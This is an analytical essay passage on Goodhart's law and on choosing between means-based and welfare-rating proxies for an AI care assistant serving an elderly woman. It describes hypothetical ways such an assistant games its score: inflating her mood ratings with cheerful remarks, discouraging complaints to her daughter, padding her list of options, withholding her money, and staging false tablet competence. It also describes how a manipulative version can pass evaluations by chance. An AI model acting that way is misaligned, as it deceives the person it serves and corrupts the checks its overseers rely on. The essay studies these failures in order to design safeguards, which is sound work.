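Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent in two cases. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, dependence changes how fast the goal rises but never makes it fall. They call this benign because the goal keeps growing even as its correlation with the score among the top plans falls to zero.

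Their other case is much worse. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors are most likely when the goal is close to zero. As the required score m increases, the expected goal among the selected plans shrinks roughly as

1 / m^(b − 1),

where a higher b means a lighter tail for the error. With m = 100 and b = 3, the expected goal is about 0.0001. With b = 4 it is about 0.000001, so here a lighter tail does more damage. At b = 4 the score is still positively correlated with the goal across all plans, and an ordinary check of the proxy would have found nothing wrong.

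This goal cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of unlimited harm, the goal has no lower bound and the error's tail is slightly heavier where the goal is worse, so the highest scores come mostly from the worst outcomes.

The woman's rating cannot exceed 10, while a count of options has no ceiling, but the error in her rating can still have a heavy tail. The error is the gap between the rating and her welfare, and her welfare could fall a very long way while the rating stays at 10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, somewhat speculatively, that the upper tail of the error may often be the lower tail of the goal in this way. If so, the danger depends less on the measure than on how bad things can get for her. Compressing the score by taking the logarithm of a count of options, as the formulas for empowerment do, does not help either. It reduces the largest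 numbers but leaves the plans in the same order, so the same plan still scores highest.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from these theorems that nobody can know the tail of the error or find the point at which optimization becomes harmful, because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system. The paper treats the harmful case as a plausible default, since the error can grow in every respect that the proxy leaves out, and it calls for a limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. But it proves no new theorem about tails, and Kwa's measurements give some reason to doubt that heavy tails are already the normal case. If the point at which optimization becomes harmful can't be found, it is also hard to know how early to stop training.

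None of these theorems alone favours either kind of proxy. The ε bound on additions to a menu applies only to means, and only if the assistant removes nothing and the woman chooses well from the longer menu. Otherwise the company has to find out how often each measure is wrong, how large its errors can be and how easily the assistant can reach them. The company will usually also have to settle for an assistant that stops well short of the highest score it could find, unless someone outside the assistant's influence can judge the results.

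## Which failure is easier to limit in practice?

Whether anyone outside the assistant's influence can judge its work depends partly on which measure the company uses. A supporter of means-based proxies could argue for them from three premises:

- Other people can check a person's means without asking her.
- A person whose means are going to waste can notice and object, whereas manipulation of her judgement removes that check.
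- Manipulation grows with a system's ability, but conversion failure does not.

If these were all true, the company could count the woman's means and rely on her to complain if they did her no good.

### Checking means without asking

Money fits the argument best because the woman's daughter can read a bank statement, and the balance doesn't depend on what her mother believes or what the assistant has told her. A solicitor can also check the lease on the mother's flat, although a legal right may be worth little to someone who can't get to the place where she would use it. Checking a list of activities takes more work, but a visitor can learn a lot from a small sample. If 28 of 140 listed activities don't really work, one who tries ten at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that doesn't. She has to pick the ten herself, because the assistant would have a reason to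 suggest activities that work, such as using the stairlift.

Goal-attainment power is much harder to check. Heitzig and Potham call for independent testers to try to break the whole system, including its models and its list of goals. A tester can compare the model's predictions with what the woman manages to do, but only for goals she pursues, and much of the score may come from goals she never tries. If she tried one new activity a week, trying all 140 would take nearly three years. Some predictions are also self-fulfilling, which Heitzig and Potham consider unavoidable when a system uses its model to make decisions. If the assistant predicts that she will get lost on the bus and so never suggests taking it, she gets no practice, and by spring she may get lost when she does take it.

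The means that are easiest to check, such as savings, are often the furthest from welfare. What a person could do with an afternoon is closer to welfare, but to check it, an outsider has to test the person or trust a model of them.

### Whether she can object in time

The woman can still complain about an unused taxi account, but not about a life the assistant has taught her to accept. This difference applies only when the manipulation changes her mind. If the assistant instead leaves her bad evenings out of the record, she still knows about them and can mention them on Sunday.

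Complaints also have to come early enough to help. Suppose the assistant keeps putting off the week by the sea to preserve her savings, and each year there is a 20 per cent chance that she becomes too frail to travel. After five years, the chance that she could still go is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Her bank balance would not reflect this loss, because the £2,000 is still there. An assistant that controls her payments could also withhold the money after she asks for it.

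A means-based score can even give the assistant a reason to discourage complaints. If the woman's daughter would cancel the eleven film services as soon as she heard that nobody watched them, one complaint would remove eleven entries from the assistant's list. The assistant would score higher by persuading the woman that she will soon find time for them. It could prevent the telephone call to her daughter without having to change how she feels about her life.

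### Does manipulation grow with ability?

The best evidence on this comes from experiments on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain each talked to one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds about a political issue. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion on a 100-point scale. But among models that companies had trained for release by their own methods, persuasion showed no reliable trend with size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, more than the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing.

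What developers train a model to do may therefore matter more than its size. In one test by Hackenburg and colleagues, a chatbot generated at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would shift the person's opinion most. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model. The methods in the study that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A company that trains an assistant on the woman's ratings might similarly teach a fairly weak system to influence her.

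More recent AI systems can out-persuade highly skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write.

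These experiments support the claim that manipulation can grow with ability, but they measured opinions about public policy after short conversations between strangers, so they can't show how far an assistant could change a woman's view of her own life over a year. In the 2025 experiments, tailoring the arguments to each person added only 0.43 points on average, but the models had little to work with beyond people's demographic details and stated opinions. The woman's assistant knows which programmes cheer her up and how she gets on with her sister.

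The other half of the premise, that conversion failure doesn't grow with ability, is less certain. A more capable assistant can find cheaper ways to pad a list and better ways to exploit errors in its model. But a spending limit caps one kind of damage. If the assistant has £100 a month and can't touch anything else she owns, it can waste at most £100 a month, however capable it is.

Words have no equally simple limit. The nearest equivalent may be a cap on how much the assistant writes and how fast. In the 2026 study, an AI held to human length and speed lost its whole advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. But those debaters still moved opinions by nearly ten points, so a capped system is still as persuasive as a very persuasive person.

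Persuasion can also affect what people do with their means. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had earned a £1 bonus could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people a new £1 and found no detectable effect of either conversation on what they donated, but people did not get back the money they had given the first time.

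An assistant scored on what the woman could still buy could use the same skill to talk her out of her holiday. That score would at least reward it for protecting her savings from a persuasive salesman. A score based on her mood might reward it for letting the salesman succeed if buying things cheered her up. With either score, the company has to watch for persuasion wherever changing her choices or answers would raise the score.

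### Making a welfare signal harder to influence

A supporter of welfare signals could reply that the mood rating is a bad example, because the assistant itself asks for the rating and chooses when. Anderson and colleagues propose opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. They would use these first for evaluation, and for training only where researchers had validated the measures. The company could combine this with other safeguards.

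| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What the assistant could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A survey weeks later | Cheering her up just before the question | Influence her a little every day |
| An unannounced time | Preparing her for the question | Avoid anything unpleasant at any hour, including physiotherapy |
| A rater it cannot reach | Exploiting her politeness, or logging only good evenings | Change what she believes and then tells the rater |
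| Several instruments | A trick that affects only one of them | Change something they all depend on, such as her standards |
| A measure kept out of training | Learning directly how to raise it | Pass because the company keeps trying new versions |

Delaying a survey helps more when the AI's influence fades quickly. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o on political opinions remained after a month. In the later study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Waiting a month before surveying people would probably remove more than half of a single conversation's effect on how they feel about their own lives, if that effect fades as the effect on political opinions does.

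But the woman's assistant talks to her every day. Suppose each day's remarks add 0.1 to the rating she would give, and 40 per cent of that effect remains after 30 days. If the effects fade at a steady rate and add up, they will eventually raise her rating by about 3.3 points, whichever day she takes the survey. Nobody knows whether influence accumulates like this, and Hackenburg's group lists repeated conversations as a subject for future work.

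Asking at unannounced times works well against occasional tricks. If a cheerful remark lifts her mood for half an hour and the question comes at a random moment in a twelve-hour day, the remark has only a 1 in 24 chance of influencing her answer. To influence most surveys, the assistant would have to keep making such remarks all day, which she or her daughter would be more likely to notice.

The results Everitt and colleagues proved show the value of a judgement from outside the assistant's influence, such as a telephone call to the woman at her daughter's house. But the caller must be free of the assistant's influence too. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). If the caller reads the assistant's cheerful weekly summary first, she may dismiss the woman's complaints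 as grumbling.

Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little information as possible, because regular surveys could turn into surveillance. That is a good reason, but voluntary follow-ups leave gaps in the data. The woman may not feel like answering after a bad month, and the assistant might encourage her to take part only after a good one. The company should therefore investigate missing answers and not just average the replies it receives.

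Using several instruments helps most when they fail for different reasons. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with outcomes specific to the decision or behaviour being studied. Two questionnaires that one person fills in on the same afternoon share most of their errors. A questionnaire, a record of who visited and a nurse's note of the person's weight are less likely to be wrong at the same time, although none of the three measures their welfare completely.

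Training on delayed outcomes can weaken the safeguard that the delay provides. Because the outcomes arrive slowly, Anderson and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict them from part of a conversation and using its predictions as a more frequent reward. They say that a standard technique for adding such rewards helps to identify which remarks mattered, but not to specify the right goal. An assistant trained this way would be optimizing a prediction of what the woman will say next month, and it could learn to imitate conversations that usually end well. They also suggest rewarding helpful habits, such as inviting a user to consider someone else's perspective. An assistant could earn that reward by ending every reply with "How might your sister see it?"

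Keeping a measure out of training prevents the assistant from learning from it, but the company can still optimize for it by accident. Suppose a follow-up survey detects a manipulative assistant nine times in ten. If the company builds 20 versions, all of them manipulative, and releases the first that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating well-being evaluations after every major update, which makes it important to find out why a version failed. A company that only adjusts the system and tries again may release a manipulative version that passed by chance.

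### Maximizing less hard

Instead of improving the measure, the company can make the assistant pursue it less strongly. In Heitzig and Potham's soft maximization, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to

2^(β_r · Q),

where Q is the long-term human power, in bits, that the system expects after the action, and β_r sets how hard it maximizes. An action that scores one bit higher is twice as likely when β_r = 1 and 32 times as likely when β_r = 5.

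Suppose the assistant is choosing among 1,000 ordinary plans with equal scores and one plan that looks better only because the assistant's model has an error.

| Setting of β_r | Chance of picking the bad plan if the error is 2 bits | Chance if the error is 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 51% |
| 5 | 51% | Almost 100% |

Soft maximization therefore protects her well against small errors but not against large ones, while quantilization limits the chance of a bad plan no matter how much the score overrates it. The company could lower β_r further, but the assistant would then make less use of true differences between plans. At β_r = 1, it has only a 0.4 per cent chance of picking a plan that really is 2 bits better than the rest. It picks a plan that is 2 bits worse a quarter as often as an ordinary one, compared with about a thousandth as often at β_r = 5.

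Heitzig and Potham describe the choice of β_r as a trade-off between these risks. A low setting allows more actions that are disempowering by their measure, while a high one favours actions that only seem empowering. The best setting depends on the size of the errors, which the company may not know. The same formula could soften the pursuit of a welfare signal, but choosing the setting would be difficult for the same reason.

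### The worse of two scores

The company could also use both measures and give each plan the lower of its two scores. Suppose it converts the woman's means and her rating to scales from 0 to 10, and that somebody could measure her welfare on the same scale. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Means | Rating | Worse of the two | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| The 64-colour lamp in place of her usual afternoons | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
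| A cheerful remark before each question | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Regular taxis to her sister's house | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| More physiotherapy | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

An assistant that maximizes means buys the lamp, and one that maximizes the rating makes cheerful remarks. An assistant that maximizes the lower of the two scores rejects the lamp because she dislikes her new afternoons, and rejects the remarks because they don't add to her means. It books the taxis, which are better for her than either.

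Using the lower of the two scores works because it can't overstate her welfare unless both scores do. If at least one score overstates her welfare by no more than e, the lower one does too, so a plan that scores 7 leaves her with welfare of at least 7 − e. An average doesn't give this protection. If the means score had no ceiling and a bigger lamp could raise it to 100, averaging it with a rating of 2 would give 51.

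The drawback is that a low score on either measure can rule out a good plan. Physiotherapy would do her the most good, but the assistant rejects it because she gives low ratings after hard sessions. The scales also matter. If the company had divided the number of activities by 20, so that all 200 on its list scored 10, her original 60 would have scored 3. The assistant would then have had no reason to consider her rating until it fell below 3 or the activity score rose to match it.

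In another plan, the assistant gives the woman a tablet lesson every evening, presses the difficult buttons itself and tells her how well she is doing. She comes to believe that she can shop, bank and book outings by herself. When the assistant asks what she can do, she says yes to dozens of new activities, and she rates her evening a 9. Both scores are now 9, so this plan wins. But she can't use the tablet without help, and the lessons have replaced her card games. Her welfare is 4, which is lower than with ordinary care.

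One action has corrupted both scores because both depend on what she believes at that moment, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is accurate. They would no longer share this dependence if a visitor watched her try the tablet on her own, because the means score would then depend on what she can do.

Even errors with separate causes will sometimes occur in the same plan, and a wide search will find such plans. Suppose one plan in 100 inflates the means score and, independently, one in 100 inflates the rating, so one in 10,000 inflates both. Among 100 plans, the chance that at least one inflates both is about 1 per cent. Among a million, about 100 will. Judging each plan by the worse of its two scores makes misleading plans rarer, but it doesn't make an unlimited search safe.

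### Keeping a measure above a floor

Much of the trouble with means-based proxies comes from maximizing them. An assistant that maximizes the woman's savings advises against every holiday. One that only has to keep her savings at £500 or more gains nothing from saving beyond that, so it can let her spend £1,500 of her £2,000 on a week by the sea.

The floor should protect particular means rather than a total number of activities. If the company only requires at least 60 activities, the assistant can replace the visits to her sister with lamp colours. If it requires that she keep her telephone, her regular taxi, £500 in savings and the right to dismiss the assistant, such swaps would break the rule. Someone can check each requirement without asking how she feels. If the assistant may add to her options but not remove any, the guarantee proved earlier for longer menus also applies, provided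 that she still chooses well.

Heitzig and Potham mention that a system could use their measure as a constraint while it optimizes something else. The constraint might be that long-term human power never decreases, or that it never falls below its starting level. Under the first, stricter rule, an assistant that raised the woman's options from 60 to 140 would then have to oppose her if she wanted a simpler life with 80. Heitzig and Potham warn that either version may be impossible to satisfy. The woman may lose abilities as she ages, whatever the assistant does. The company could instead require that the assistant never leave her worse off than she would have been without it, but somebody would have to estimate how she would have managed alone.

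A floor under her rating can detect a conversion failure that no list of means would reveal, such as pain or loneliness, and it gives the assistant no reason to push her from a contented 7 to a sedated 10. But the incentive to manipulate her returns when she most needs help. If the floor is 6 and her honest rating falls to 5, a cheerful remark may be the easiest way to bring it back to 6.

Which proxy is better can therefore depend on what the assistant has to do. If it had to maximize a measure and could swap one option for another, a well-protected rating might serve the woman better than a count of activities, because she would at least complain about the lamp. A short list of protected means would usually be safer than a minimum rating if the assistant only had to meet a minimum standard, because other people can check the list and the assistant would gain little by influencing her mood.

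The company could also use both, making the list of protected means a firm constraint and the welfare survey an audit that never enters the assistant's training. If her rating fell from 6 to 4 while all her means were intact, someone would visit to find out what the list had missed. Someone should also visit if her rating rose from 6 to 9 although nothing in her days had changed. A person would then decide what to do, so the assistant would have less to gain from raising or lowering her rating.

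This arrangement doesn't settle what the assistant should pursue above the floor. If the company told it to maximize subscription income, it might run her savings down to exactly £500. The audit might catch this, but only if she minded or understood what had happened to her money. It would be safer for the assistant to carry out her own requests, with a spending limit and a preference for things an ordinary carer might do. But a persuasive assistant could influence her requests too.
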